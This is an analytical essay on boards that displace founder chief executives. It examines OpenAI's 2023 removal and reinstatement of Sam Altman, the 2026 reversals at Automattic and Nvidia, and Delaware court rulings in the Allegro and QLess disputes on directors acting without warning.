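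According to The Mendocino Voice, McCauley testified that she and other directors heard reports of Altman and Brockman phoning employees to say "There's been an evil coup". Her account is second-hand, and she was describing her opponents.

On Saturday Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, wrote to staff that neither malfeasance nor anything in the company's financial, business, safety or security practices had led the board to dismiss Altman. He blamed a breakdown in communication between Altman and the board. Lightcap presumably meant to calm people, but he also ruled out most of the reasons that would have justified so drastic a step, and the directors offered no others.

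The directors also seem to have wavered. According to the Daily Journal, Altman told the court that they asked him on Saturday morning to come back, and in a text to Murati he complained that they had been saying so all weekend. By Sunday night Murati was telling him that they were convinced he had to go. That day, in a second statement, quoted by Field, they stood by the decision and blamed Altman's "lack of transparency in his interactions with the board", which restated the reason they had given on Friday. Murati, who was already working to bring Altman back, apparently refused to sign it. The directors replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch.

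Late on Sunday Microsoft, which had pledged $13 billion to OpenAI, announced that Altman and Brockman would run a new Microsoft research team (Fortune, 2023). Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, offered to hire everyone else at OpenAI. On Monday about 700 employees signed a letter threatening to follow Altman to Microsoft. The number of signatories soon passed 750, from a staff that 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026) puts at about 770. The signatories complained of "the process through which you terminated Sam Altman" and of the board's decision to replace Murati.

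Murati had signed first. Sutskever, who had written the case against Altman and told him of his dismissal, signed too. Fortune (2023) reports that he later said he regretted his part. On Tuesday, November 21, the board agreed to rehire Altman. Only one of the four directors who had dismissed him, D'Angelo, kept a seat.

### Why the reason persuaded so few people

Employees could not check the published reason, because it concerned what Altman had told a handful of people in private. They would naturally judge it by their own experience of him. If the directors had instead cited his inaccurate report about the three GPT-4 enhancements, people who had worked on those features could have checked the accusation and told their colleagues whether it was right.

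The directors named no harm to the company or the public, while everyone could see the harm the dismissal was doing. By Friday night, employees could count the senior people who had left. Of the two harms weighed in the evidence-threshold formula, they could see the harm of a failed removal but had no figure for the harm of keeping Altman, or even a description of it.

People guessed at the reasons the board had not given. Field recalls conspiracy theories circulating on X straight after the announcement. Microsoft's executives wondered about fraud, financial misconduct, security risks and ethical violations, according to The American Bazaar. When no scandal emerged, the guesses became less flattering to the board. Slashdot's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella Testifies In OpenAI Trial* quotes Nadella saying the directors "could have explained to me what are the incidents". Since they did not,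 he supposed that there had been jealousies or poor communication, and he called the affair "amateur city". Nadella had billions of dollars at stake and took Altman's side, so he is not a neutral judge of the directors' competence, but it was an obvious question to ask what the incidents were. He also testified that a director should have called him beforehand, Courthouse News reported. The board needed his support more than any other outsider's.

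Altman's side had a story that anyone could repeat. Calling his removal a "coup" made the board the culprit and Altman the victim, and it moved the argument from what he had told the board to how the board had treated him. Employees had seen some of that treatment but knew nothing about what he had told the board. The removal was not a coup in Powell and Thyne's strict sense, but people kept using the word. In May 2026 the Financial Times' *Satya Nadella says the attempt to remove Sam Altman from OpenAI* still had "2023 coup attempt" in its subheading. Used that loosely, the word also fits what happened next, when employees and an investor used the threat of a mass departure to push out most of a lawfully appointed board.

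The announcement's vagueness cannot fully explain why the board lost support. Murati texted Altman that the directors had "walked me through all the reasons and the issues with you", and Sutskever had compiled much of the evidence himself. They were the two best-informed people in the company, and both changed sides within three days, so a fuller announcement would not have kept everyone behind the board.

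### Why the directors said so little

Witnesses at the 2026 trial blamed bad legal advice, but outside experts thought poor governance was a more likely cause (Atkins, 2026, *OpenAI Ouster About Governance, Not Bad Counsel, Pros Say*). A lawyer would have reason to recommend brevity, because a specific accusation can bring a libel suit and a dismissed executive can contest any stated reason in court. Altman was texting Murati about "crazy lawsuits against me". But the directors had already implied in public that he was dishonest, so they took on much of the legal risk of an accusation without the benefit of supporting it with evidence.

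Confidentiality explains some of the board's silence. Publicizing the complaint about Microsoft's uncleared test in India would have embarrassed OpenAI's main partner during a crisis. But Nadella was asking for details in private, and a confidentiality agreement could have covered that conversation.

The need to protect sources was a more serious obstacle. Most of the screenshots in Sutskever's memo came from Murati, and many details would have identified her just as she took charge of Altman's former subordinates. The directors were shielding her as a witness while relying on her to vouch for the decision, which she could hardly do without giving up that protection. Field reports Toner's testimony that Murati refused to serve as interim chief executive unless the board could "legitimize" the decision, and that she would not tell her team how much her own conversations with the directors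 had contributed to it. Toner said Murati was waiting to see which way the wind blew and "didn't realize that she was the wind". Toner was on the losing side and her description is bitter, but it also points to a failure of planning, since the directors could have settled on Thursday what Murati would say on Friday.

None of these reasons applies to what the directors knew first-hand. In May 2024, after the company's inquiry had closed, Toner told a podcast that the board had learned from Twitter that ChatGPT had been released. She also said that Altman had withheld information, misrepresented events and in some cases lied outright (Fortune, 2024). The board could have cited the ChatGPT example on the day of the dismissal without exposing an informant, and the undisclosed ownership of the startup fund was also available to cite that day. In her first interview, in December 2023, Toner had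 mainly said that the board's aim was to make OpenAI better able to achieve its mission, and had accused the company of using an "intimidation tactic" to get her to restore Altman (Fortune, 2023).

It is hard to say whether such examples would have been enough in November. Each is fairly mild on its own, and a skeptical employee might have asked why Altman had to be dismissed that afternoon for failing to warn the board about a product launch a year earlier. But that argument would have been about Altman's conduct, on which the directors had a case to make.

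### Money, process and fear of collapse

Employees also had a financial interest in Altman's return, regardless of how good the board's reasons were. Most had held contracts with equity since 2019, and the company had been preparing a sale in which they could cash out some of their shares. Achiam, the OpenAI employee who later defended Altman's character, testified in 2026 that his stake was worth more than $50 million, KTVU reported. That figure reflects two and a half more years of growth, but it gives some idea of what a long-serving employee stood to lose if the company fell apart.

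The letter is weak evidence of the signers' motives. They wrote about process and mission, but people protecting the value of their shares would probably have written the same. The number of signatures is also less informative than it looks, because the more than nine in ten employees who signed did not decide independently. Once half the staff had signed, anyone who held out faced staying at a company that most of their colleagues had left, and Microsoft's offer had removed most of the risk of leaving.

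The questions people asked before the letter are better evidence than the letter itself that the reason given had failed to convince people. An employee asked on Friday about a specific incident, and Murati pressed the directors for a fuller justification. Someone who cared only about the share price would have had little reason to ask either question.

Some people signed even though they didn't approve of Altman and weren't thinking mainly of money. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, told the jury she signed because she feared the staff would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she expected to care less about safety. According to the account on SarkariForms, she thought Altman's return was the best way to keep OpenAI from falling apart. Murati has given the same reason for what she did, most recently at a conference in June 2026, where she said OpenAI would probably have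 broken up if she had not acted. Nadella also feared a mass departure, though he added that it would have been bad for Microsoft.

Fear that the company would collapse also explains Sutskever's switch better than greed does. He owned the same shares when he signed the dismissal on Thursday as when he signed the letter on Monday, but by Monday the company's survival was in doubt. A collapse would have destroyed both his fortune and his life's work, so his signature cannot show which mattered more to him.

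The order of events suggests that the board's reason for the firing mattered most at the start. Between Friday afternoon and late Sunday, employees had doubts and many questions but no collective plan. Once Microsoft's offer was public, they could move there together. An explanation that staff could check might have divided them on Friday and given the directors time to negotiate, but by Monday it would probably have changed few minds.

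### The WilmerHale review

In December 2023 the new board ordered an outside inquiry. Bret Taylor, the board's chair, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, oversaw it. Both had joined the board under the deal that brought Altman back. After interviewing several law firms, they chose two lawyers from WilmerHale (OpenAI, 2023). The lawyers held dozens of interviews, some with members of the old board, and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary a few paragraphs long.

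WilmerHale found that the old board had "acted within its broad discretion" in dismissing Altman, and that his conduct "did not mandate removal". Very little that a chief executive does obliges a board to dismiss them, so the second finding is compatible with the first and leaves open whether the dismissal was reasonable. After the findings, the new board nevertheless declared full confidence in Altman and Brockman.

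The lawyers concluded that the board removed Altman because trust had broken down, not because of concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development, OpenAI's finances, or its statements to investors and customers. This seems to conflict with the directors' complaints about safety approvals. Both could be true if the directors did not think any product was dangerous, and thought only that they could not rely on what Altman told them about the checks. But the published summary describes no incidents, so readers cannot test this or any other interpretation.

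WilmerHale's most critical findings concerned procedure. The directors had acted on an "abridged timeframe", without warning key stakeholders, making a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond. They expected his removal to ease internal management problems and did not foresee that it would destabilize the company. WilmerHale also judged that the November announcement had accurately described the board's decision and its reasons. The announcement included the phrase "deliberative review process", which is accurate only if a board can deliberate properly without a full inquiry and without hearing from the person concerned.

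Taylor told reporters on a call that the review had also concluded that the old board acted in good faith (OODA Loop, 2024). Those words do not appear in the written summary, although they counter the most damaging accusation against the directors.

OpenAI never released a full report. Zilis, the former director with close ties to Musk, testified that the failure to tell the public what had happened was her greatest concern about the affair, according to Robertson and colleagues. Her ties to Musk do not weaken that criticism. Two directors who owed their seats to the settlement commissioned the inquiry, received its results and recommended that the board endorse Altman's return. They may have had proper reasons to withhold the rest, such as promises to witnesses. Still, the public could not check either the first explanation, that Altman was "not consistently candid", or the last, a "loss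 of trust".

### What the trial added, and what it did not decide

The details came out only at the 2026 trial, where Toner, McCauley, Murati and Sutskever described incidents under oath. The court also released messages that showed Murati on both sides of the dispute within days. Altman answered that he had not been trying to deceive the board and felt bad about the "misunderstandings". He also doubted that a lack of candor was the full reason for his dismissal, so the parties still disagreed about the reason two and a half years later.

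Neither the jury nor the judge ruled on whether Altman had misled the directors, whether they were right to dismiss him, or whether their successors should have kept him. Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026) reports that the nine jurors took less than two hours and stopped at the first question on the form, deciding that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, but the judge adopted it as the court's own. Musk had also asked the court to remove Altman, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), so a win for him might have put Altman's position before the judge. OpenAI's lawyer called the result "substantive", meaning that Musk had held his claims back to use against a competitor. Musk's lawyer plans to appeal.

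Even a verdict on the merits might have added little to what is known about the firing. Lopatto (2026), who covered the closing arguments, thought that Musk's lawyer had never convincingly connected the firing to his case. The firing came up mainly because it helped Musk's side to attack Altman's credibility, as Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* describes, while OpenAI's lawyers defended his honesty. Neither side had much reason to establish whether the old board had handled its evidence well, so the testimony covers Altman's honesty in much more detail than the directors' judgment.

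### Other vague notices

Boards often explain a departure badly or not at all, usually with little consequence. Despite this, Gentry, Harrison, Quigley and colleagues (2021) used press coverage and company filings to sort departures by cause in *A database of CEO turnover and dismissal in S&P 1500 firms, 2000–2018*. They separated dismissals for poor performance from dismissals for misconduct or legal trouble. OpenAI's announcement would be hard to classify on its wording alone, because a lack of candor could fit either category. When a company won't say whether an exit was forced or voluntary, David Larcker and Brian Tayan of Stanford suggest looking at signs such as the executive's age, the length of notice and whether a successor is ready.

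Investors trying to interpret such signs only have to decide what to do with their shares, whereas OpenAI's employees had to decide whether to keep working there, and they could act together. Departing executives also tend to accept an agreed statement, often in return for money, and leave quietly. Altman had agreed to nothing, so he was free to give his own version to anyone.

The wording made this worse. The directors came close to calling Altman a liar and then declined to back it up, which gave his allies a reason to fight without helping the board's supporters defend the decision. A bland notice that he was stepping down would have accused nobody, so the board would have had nothing to prove. A detailed explanation would have given its supporters something to argue with.

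Giving more detailed reasons does not guarantee that a leader's removal will last. Market Basket's directors gave somewhat more definite reasons for firing Demoulas in 2014, and the staff still brought him back. Giving no reason doesn't avoid the problem either. Nvidia gave none for Jensen Huang's departure in November 2026, and he also returned.

OpenAI's directors could not have stopped Microsoft from making its offer, but before the announcement they could have asked Murati whether she would defend the decision to the staff and tell them what she had told the board. If she had refused, the directors would have learned on Thursday that the removal was unlikely to last, while Altman was still chief executive and nobody outside the board had been accused of anything.

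## Automattic and Nvidia, 2026: two founders displaced and restored

In autumn 2026 the boards of two more technology companies, Automattic and Nvidia, each displaced a founder who was also chief executive, and both founders were back within two weeks. OpenAI's directors had lost to an employee revolt. Automattic's founder regained control by means that nobody has explained. Nvidia's founder returned after a steep fall in the share price and a public request from the president of the United States.

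### Thirty-three hours at Automattic

Automattic owns the publishing service WordPress.com and the social network Tumblr. Its chief executive, Matt Mullenweg, helped create WordPress, the free software behind more than 40% of the web, and founded the company two years later. On September 9, 2026, its six-member board voted to put him on paid leave. Roytburg (2026), in *Inside the 33-hour failed boardroom coup to overthrow Wordpress founder Matt Mullenweg*, reports that most of the board had mentored him for years and that the vote seemed to come without warning.

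Mullenweg himself told employees about the leave in a Slack message. He wrote that a colleague had "conspired" with three directors "behind my back", and that he had voted against the leave. The other two directors' votes are not public. Thirty-three hours later he was back in control, and he greeted the staff with a joke about comebacks and a link to the song "Mama Said Knock You Out". By then the three directors, the chief financial officer and the chief legal officer were gone.

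None of the directors has said publicly what worried them, and Mullenweg won't discuss it. It was most likely a lawsuit by WP Engine, a company that sells hosting for WordPress sites. WP Engine sued Automattic and Mullenweg in October 2024 for attempted extortion, and later added antitrust claims that could let it collect three times its damages. Roytburg reports that Mullenweg pursued the fight himself, though most companies would have left it to their lawyers, and that 159 employees have left over it. WP Engine also accused him of bad faith during the case, partly over what it called the implausible loss of devices that held messages it was seeking. Richard Painter, a law professor, told Roytburg that when a company fails to preserve evidence, "the judge can assume the worst."

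A director who believed that accusation would have had good reason to separate Mullenweg from the case quickly, because nobody can restore lost messages. The chief legal officer's departure also fits this explanation. But the explanation is still a guess, and a quarrel about something else would fit the public facts about as well. The suit was nearly two years old by September, and the ruling that revived the antitrust claims cannot have prompted the vote, because it came two weeks later. In October the same judge said he was leaning against punishing Automattic over the messages, although he thought its former lawyers had exaggerated their efforts to save them.

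### Why paid leave did not hold

Even some investors do not know how Mullenweg came back. A person familiar with BlackRock's stake told Roytburg that they had learned of the leave from news reports and could not see how "he basically reinstated himself". He could plausibly have done it through shareholder votes. Shareholders elect directors and can often replace them at short notice, so a founder who has a majority of the votes, alone or with allies, can remove the directors who suspended him. The directors may also have resigned because they expected to lose such a contest. Or the board's vote to suspend him may have had a legal flaw, since only three of the six directors are known to have supported it. All three directors Mullenweg accused are gone, which suggests a struggle for control more than a change of heart, because directors who had changed their minds could have stayed.

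A reversible measure such as paid leave needs less evidence than a dismissal, but that advantage shrinks when the leader can strike back. Suppose that a mistaken leave does a fifth as much harm as a mistaken dismissal (*W* = 0.2 instead of 1), that leave prevents the feared harm equally well, and that *M* is still 19. If the step is certain to hold, the threshold falls from 5% for dismissal to about 1% for leave. If it has an even chance of holding and a failed attempt does 2 units of harm, as before, the threshold falls only from 15% to 11.5%. With a one-in-four chance, it falls from 35% to 32%.

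A failed attempt to put a leader on leave does almost as much damage as a failed attempt to dismiss him, because the directors who tried it lose their seats either way and the leader learns who opposed him. In two days, Automattic lost half its board and two senior officers who might have restrained its chief executive.

Leave also removes a chief executive's authority over the staff, but not any shareholder votes they hold. When Market Basket's directors suspended Demoulas in 2025, his sisters controlled most of the votes, and the suspension held. A board therefore needs to know who can replace its directors before it chooses between leave and dismissal.

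The directors' silence probably hurt them as well. Employees first heard about the leave from Mullenweg, who described a conspiracy, and nobody offered them another version. The headline of Roytburg's *Fortune* article calls the episode a "failed boardroom coup", although the directors had only voted for paid leave. But if Mullenweg won through shareholder votes, even an excellent explanation to the staff would have made little difference.

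### Nvidia: from denial to resignation

Nvidia dominates the market for chips that train and run AI models. Jensen Huang co-founded it and had led it for 33 years. Hanson's *Nvidia Shuts Door on Jensen Huang Comeback Hours After He Offers* dates the crisis from October 29, 2026, when *The New York Times* reported that US intelligence had linked Jensen Huang to Alice Huang. She was a former executive at Megaspeed, a cloud computing firm in Singapore, and some officials suspected her of working for China's Ministry of State Security. The Justice Department was already investigating Megaspeed over possible breaches of export controls on advanced chips. China dismissed the allegations.

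According to Bloomberg's *Whatever. I don’t care* (2026), people at Nvidia had questioned Huang about the relationship in late 2025, and he had denied being unfaithful to his wife. After the October report, he told Bloomberg that his dealings with Alice Huang were "all completely normal and not unusual". Most directors were his longtime investors, business partners and friends, and they were reluctant to act or even comment.

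On November 6 the *Financial Times* quoted US officials who said the relationship had been romantic. Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, went to Huang's house to confront him, and Huang confessed. Even then, most directors did not want to take a public position until Teter told them they had to.

Two days later Nvidia announced that a committee of independent directors would investigate. The board said it had confidence in Huang and "no reason to believe" that anyone had obtained company secrets or harmed national security. The same day, in an email published as Nvidia's *A Message to Our Company*, Huang told employees that he had been unfaithful. On the security concerns, he said only that he supported the investigation and would cooperate. On November 10 the independent directors hired Joon Kim, a former acting US attorney, and his law firm to run the investigation, Nvidia said.

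On November 11, *The New York Times* reported that Huang had also had a relationship with a vice president at Nvidia. The directors met remotely that day, talked late into the night and accepted his resignation. Nvidia announced the resignation the next morning without giving a reason and thanked him for his "immeasurable contributions". Colette Kress, the chief financial officer, became interim chief executive, and Harvey Jones, a director since 1993, became the board's first chair.

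On November 17 Jones told investors that Huang had resigned voluntarily, but Bloomberg had reported that the directors gave him no choice. Both accounts can be accurate in a narrow sense, since someone who signs a resignation letter to avoid dismissal has still resigned. A board that accepts a resignation does not have to find that the leader did anything wrong, so when Nvidia's directors later wanted Huang back, they had no finding of their own to withdraw.

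### The official ground and the security fear

The board gave its reason on November 17, five days after the announcement. Hanson reports that Jones said Huang had left after disclosing "personal behavior inconsistent with the company's code of conduct, standards, and cultural norms". Jones did not specify the behavior and refused to answer questions about the resignation and the investigation. He did not cite the suspicion of espionage as a reason.

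The facts behind this ground were no longer in dispute. Huang had admitted the affair with Alice Huang after about a year of denials, and in later testimony he spoke of "affairs" in the plural. An admission would have met any standard of proof the directors applied to a breach of the code.

The security fear was that Chinese intelligence had used the relationship to get at Nvidia's chips or secrets. Nobody has published evidence that Jensen Huang knowingly helped. The attorney general, Todd Blanche, told reporters in November that the Justice Department had not concluded whether Alice Huang was a spy. In his December 3 testimony to a Senate committee, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (Huang, 2026), Jensen Huang denied ever giving her confidential information or believing that she worked for Chinese intelligence, and said that the government had never warned him about her. His denial carries limited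 weight because he had also denied the affair.

The order of events suggests that the fear did not decide the matter. By November 8 the directors knew about the suspicion and the confession, yet they kept Huang and declared their confidence in him. They let him go three days later, after a report about an employee with no reported connection to China. That report pointed to a breach of workplace rules and suggested that his November 8 confession had been incomplete.

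His departure was therefore mostly a response to past misconduct. It was preemptive only insofar as the directors also feared what might follow. But the misconduct and the fear overlap, because anyone who discovers a chief executive's hidden relationship can blackmail him, even if no secret has ever been disclosed. The directors could have made that argument without proving that Alice Huang was a spy. They never made it in public, so people who thought the spy story was flimsy could dismiss the matter as private.

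### The refusal and the campaign

On the morning of November 17, Huang posted on X that he had not lived up to Nvidia's standards and would be "honored" to return if the board wanted him. That evening, Jones opened the company's earnings call by saying that the board had unanimously accepted Huang's resignation and did not intend to reinstate him. Nvidia reported record quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, more than double that of a year earlier. None of the eight analysts who spoke asked about Huang by name.

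A campaign for his return was already under way. Current and former employees, investors and other supporters, including Elon Musk, signed an online petition. One ally told the *Financial Times* that they were rallying technology leaders to press the board and seeking the White House's support. *Nvidia board votes unanimously to reinstate Jensen Huang* (Nolan, 2026) reports that by Friday Paul Graham, who founded the startup incubator Y Combinator, had written that everyone in tech thought the board had made a huge mistake, "Except the board".

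Investors had taken the resignation fairly calmly at first. The shares opened 12% to 14% lower on November 12 but were down only about 4% around midday, according to Inquisitr's *Jensen Huang resigns as Nvidia names Colette Kress interim CEO* (2026). They fell sharply in the week of the refusal, and the sell-off spread to other AI companies. When Nvidia announced Huang's return on November 23, the shares opened 33% higher, at $165.57. That implies a price of about $124 the previous Friday, about 48% below October's record of $239.24.

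Huang's absence cannot explain all of that fall, since investors were also worried about the investigations and about AI spending in general. The jump on his return is better evidence of how much they valued him, because it came within minutes of a single piece of news, but part of it may have reflected relief that the president was on the company's side.

Directors are right to consider a fall of that size. They had learned that *W*, the harm from a wrongful removal in the threshold formula, was much higher than they had probably assumed, and a higher *W* requires stronger evidence. But the share price was not evidence of whether Huang had been honest with them or was a security risk, because investors had no access to Kim's inquiry.

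President Trump reversed his position before the board did. On the day of the resignation, he wrote that only Tim Cook of Apple could take Huang's place. Four days later, he said he "would not mind" seeing Huang back. On Sunday, November 22, he spoke to Huang and publicly called for his reinstatement. Orton (2026), in *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote*, reports that moments before Monday's announcement, Trump told a PBS correspondent that Huang was "back where he should be", then added that Huang hopefully would be soon.

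Trump later told CNBC that "the board decided to do what we wanted them to do." *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO* (Huamani and Madhani, 2026) reports that when an interviewer asked whether he had called into the board meeting, he declined to say but answered, "Basically, I was represented at the board." His claim of influence is more credible than many such claims by politicians, because he seems to have known the outcome before the public did and Nvidia acknowledged that senior officials had contributed. Nvidia also needs government licenses to sell some of its chips in China, so its directors had strong reason to give the president's request more weight than other opinions.

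### Satisfied about his candor

When Nvidia announced the reinstatement, it said the board had voted unanimously after a series of discussions and meetings with Huang, and was now "satisfied with respect to Mr. Huang's candor and ability to lead". Jones had not mentioned candor when he explained the resignation six days earlier. The directors had little reason to reassure the public about Huang's candor unless they had doubted it themselves.

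The directors cited only their conversations with Huang as the basis for this judgment. Kim's team had been investigating for less than two weeks, and the board promised in the same announcement that the inquiry would "proceed to conclusion". Conversation is a poor way to test someone who had denied the affair for a year, confessed only after officials had described it to a newspaper, and apparently left another relationship out of his apology. A dishonest executive who wanted the job back would have reassured the directors just as an honest one would. The directors may have checked his answers against what the investigators had found so far, but they did not say they had.

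The board relied on "input from senior levels of the United States government" and said it was confident that Huang's return posed no security risk. The government is better placed than any board to know what Chinese intelligence is doing, so its view was worth having. But that view came from an administration whose president was publicly asking for Huang's return. According to Trump, Blanche confirmed that the government had no evidence of unlawful conduct by Huang. That assurance is narrower than the board's conclusion, because an executive can be a security risk without breaking any law.

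The investigation had not cleared Huang by December 5. On December 4, Nvidia told the Securities and Exchange Commission that its quarterly report would be late because it had found "material weaknesses" in its financial controls, meaning flaws serious enough that a significant error in its accounts might go unnoticed, according to *Nvidia material weaknesses delay its 10-Q as board probe reaches Puri* (Dina, 2026). The company blamed senior management, which had "failed to set an appropriate tone at the top" and had not reported relationships as company policy requires. Nvidia had not missed such a deadline since 2006, and its shares fell 7.8%, according to Inquisitr's *Nvidia delays quarterly report over Jensen Huang probe, shares fall 7.8%* (2026).

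The inquiry, which began with Alice Huang, now also covers Jensen Huang's relationships with employees, possible breaches of export rules, and a relationship between Nvidia's former head of sales, Ajay Puri, and a former sales leader at the server maker Super Micro Computer. The notice makes the directors' statement about Jensen Huang's candor look premature, because eleven days after they declared themselves satisfied, their investigators were still looking into relationships that he might have been obliged to report. The notice does not prove that he misled the directors in November, since it concerns earlier conduct by senior managers as a group.

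At the Senate hearing on December 3, members of both parties questioned Huang about whether Nvidia's chips had reached China, and some accused him of lying about sales there, according to CBS News' *5 key takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony*. Huang said he had not believed that Megaspeed was diverting chips, and that Nvidia was still looking into it.

### Thin evidence or outside pressure

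In *NVIDIA Board Reinstates Jensen Huang* (Tsai, 2026), Michael Tsai, a software developer with a widely read blog, argues that the board acted on thin evidence. He describes the reporting as full of innuendo and poorly sourced, and lists what remained unclear, including whether Alice Huang was a spy and whether Nvidia had broken any export rules. He adds that China hawks in the government and rival AI companies that fear open models had their own reasons to want Jensen Huang gone. On this view, the reinstatement corrected an overreaction. But Tsai also says that there was "some smoke", and that Jensen Huang's undisputed personal conduct had led to violations of company policy.

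Tsai's doubts are well founded when applied to the security fear, but they weaken the board's stated reason much less, because Huang had admitted the conduct.

Several academics thought the board had given in. Kathleen Day of Johns Hopkins University called it "crazy" to bow to pressure and bring back someone who had hurt the company's reputation, and said shareholders should demand a new board. Daniel Kinderman, a political scientist, said the idea of an independent board "sort of goes out the window" if a president tells it what to do. AsiaOne's *Nvidia board joins Jensen Huang under scrutiny after reinstating embattled CEO* (2026) quotes both. Dan Ives, an analyst who eight days earlier had seen "no chance" that Huang would return, welcomed the reinstatement but similarly said the board "knew it had no choice".

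The timing supports the academics' account. Between the refusal on November 17 and the reversal on November 23, the investigators published nothing that cleared Huang. The share price fell, prominent founders joined the campaign, and the president asked for him back. Huang may have persuaded the directors when they talked, but they had known him for years, and it would be a remarkable coincidence if he had become convincing in the same week as these events.

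Pressure explains Huang's departure nearly as well as his return. People inside Nvidia had been asking about the relationship since 2025, but the board announced an inquiry only after a newspaper report and a push from its own lawyer, and it accepted his resignation within a day of another report. The directors reacted to outside events at each stage and did not seem to have decided beforehand what should happen to a chief executive who had an undisclosed relationship.

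That left them with little to defend once the shares fell. Jones could point to a code of conduct that Huang had broken, but he cited nothing that made removal the penalty. Many of Huang's supporters accepted that he had behaved badly and argued that Nvidia needed him anyway. Nvidia's chair gave a more definite reason than OpenAI's directors, who had failed to say what Altman had done. Huang had admitted the facts behind that reason, but the decision still lasted less than two weeks.

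The directors could have put Huang on leave on November 11 until Kim reported. Then they would not have had to refuse his return on November 17 or vouch for his candor on November 23. Investors might have sold the shares anyway, and Trump might have asked for an early end to the leave, but the board could have told both that the investigation was unfinished.

The failed removal of Nvidia's founder did less damage to oversight than the one at Automattic. Jones is still chair, a post that did not exist before November 12, and a new committee of independent directors oversees national security and export controls. The company is also looking for a chief compliance officer who will report to a board committee. AsiaOne reports that Peter Cohan of Babson College argued that the board was endangering the company by giving in to Trump, because Huang "has seen that he can do anything he wants". Huang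 also announced in his Senate testimony that Nvidia's chief security officer would now report directly to him.

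## Allegro and CBS: Delaware courts on directors who act first

Pressure from staff and investors brought Altman back to OpenAI in November 2023. In two earlier disputes, Delaware judges had to decide how far directors could go in acting first against someone who might otherwise act against them.

A US company can incorporate in any state, and that state's law governs dealings among the company's directors, officers and shareholders, wherever its offices are. Many large companies choose Delaware. Its Court of Chancery hears these disputes without a jury, sometimes within days, and appeals go to the Delaware Supreme Court. Judges in other states draw on both courts' decisions. According to *Klaassen v. Allegro Dev. Corp*, a Stetson University paper on the first dispute below, Florida's courts rely heavily on Delaware corporate law.

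### A dismissal without warning

In 1984 Eldon Klaassen founded Allegro, a Dallas company that makes software for energy traders. In 2007 and 2008 two investment firms bought about 30% of it for $40 million. Klaassen kept a majority of the votes but shared control of the five-member board. The other members were one director from each investment firm and two outsiders, George Patrich Simpkins and Raymond Hood, whom Klaassen had chosen and the investors had approved.

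In *Klaassen v. Allegro Development Corporation, et al* (2013), Vice Chancellor Laster of the Delaware Court of Chancery, who later decided the Market Basket case, described what went wrong at Allegro. The company had forecast revenue of $85 million for 2010 and took in less than $35 million. Klaassen repeatedly led the directors to expect a good quarter, then reported a bad one after it had closed. In summer 2012 he fired the head of sales four days before the end of a quarter, with no replacement, although the directors had asked him to wait.

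The directors were therefore reacting mostly to past failures. Only their secrecy was preemptive, because they feared what Klaassen would do if he knew he was about to lose his job. One of the investors' directors, Robert Forlenza, testified that they did not want "an irate CEO with access to code, with access to cash" and with employees he could turn against the change. OpenAI's directors kept their vote secret for a similar reason.

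From August to October the four directors discussed the removal without Klaassen, but they did not hide their complaints from him. In July Hood told him that the investors' directors needed only one more vote to dismiss him. In September both outside directors warned him that his job was in danger, and Simpkins sent him written advice on how to keep it. Klaassen replied with a proposed management structure, which Simpkins thought missed nearly everything he had said.

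Hood also gathered evidence without exposing the plan, by asking the chief marketing officer, who had just resigned, why he was leaving. An executive who has already resigned has less reason than a current one to warn the boss. The man said Klaassen demeaned his team and shut down good projects that were not his own idea, and this settled the matter for Simpkins.

The vote came at a regular board meeting on November 1, 2012. Hood had emailed Klaassen to say that the general counsel and the finance chief should attend to discuss the investors' right to have their shares bought back. He later admitted that this was a ruse, and that he wanted the two men there to secure the company's bank accounts and intellectual property. Near the end of the meeting, the four directors asked Klaassen to leave the room, confirmed their decision in about fifteen minutes, called him back and voted. Klaassen abstained,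 and Hood took over his job.

### Why Klaassen lost

Klaassen sued seven months later, arguing among other things that the directors had owed him notice of their plan and had deceived him. In *Klaassen v. Allegro Development Corporation* (2014), the Delaware Supreme Court rejected the argument about notice. Directors have no right to notice of a regular meeting, so they have no right to a list of what it will decide, unless the company's bylaws give them one. Every director must receive notice of a special meeting, however, and a special meeting held without it is unlawful. The four directors' planning calls did not break this rule, because the board took no official action until November 1.

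Klaassen had relied on four older rulings. In one of them, *Adlerstein v. Wertheimer* (2002), directors used a special meeting to issue stock that stripped a colleague of voting control. The judge undid the transaction because the colleague, if warned, could have used his votes to remove them first. Klaassen wanted to turn such cases into a general rule that a board must warn any director who has the power to change its membership. Laster had doubted that such a rule fit a law that puts the board in charge of the company. The justices said the older cases did not help Klaassen, since three concerned special meetings and the fourth involved a different kind of company, but they left open whether those cases were still good law.

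The complaint about deception depended on the difference between a void act and a voidable one. A void act has no legal effect from the start, and the people involved ordinarily cannot make it valid by accepting it. A voidable act stands unless someone with a right to object persuades a court to set it aside, and that person can lose the right through their own behavior. The justices reasoned that a claim of deception is based on fairness, not on a statute or bylaw, so deception could make Klaassen's removal voidable at most. They overruled any earlier decision that implied otherwise.

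That defeated his case, because he had spent months acting as if he accepted his removal. He helped Hood learn the business, negotiated a consulting contract under which he would report to the chief executive, and commented on Hood's employment agreement. He also had Hood taken off the audit committee because Hood was now an employee. In law this is acquiescence, which does not require a conscious intention to approve. Laster had also held that Klaassen waited too long, since Hood had by then hired a new team and made commitments to customers. The justices decided the case on acquiescence and did not rule on delay.

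They also never decided whether Hood's false email would have undone the removal if Klaassen had objected at once. They added that Delaware's courts do not approve of deception as a way to run a company.

The directors who dismissed Klaassen had secured the bank accounts, but he kept his shares. In the same case, Laster upheld his use of those shares to remove Simpkins from the board and elect a new director.

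### Secrecy and lying

A later case came closer to settling how much directors may conceal. QLess, a California software company, removed its co-founder Alex Bäcker as chief executive in June 2019 after an investigation into workplace complaints. Bäcker resisted, then expressed support for his successor. That November, he and his father, also a director, briefly outnumbered the only other director and used a board meeting to take back control. Reynolds (2021) explains in *Delaware High Court Agrees Proof of Director Deception Is Enough* that they broke no formal rule, but the courts reversed their actions because Bäcker had used deception to carry them out.

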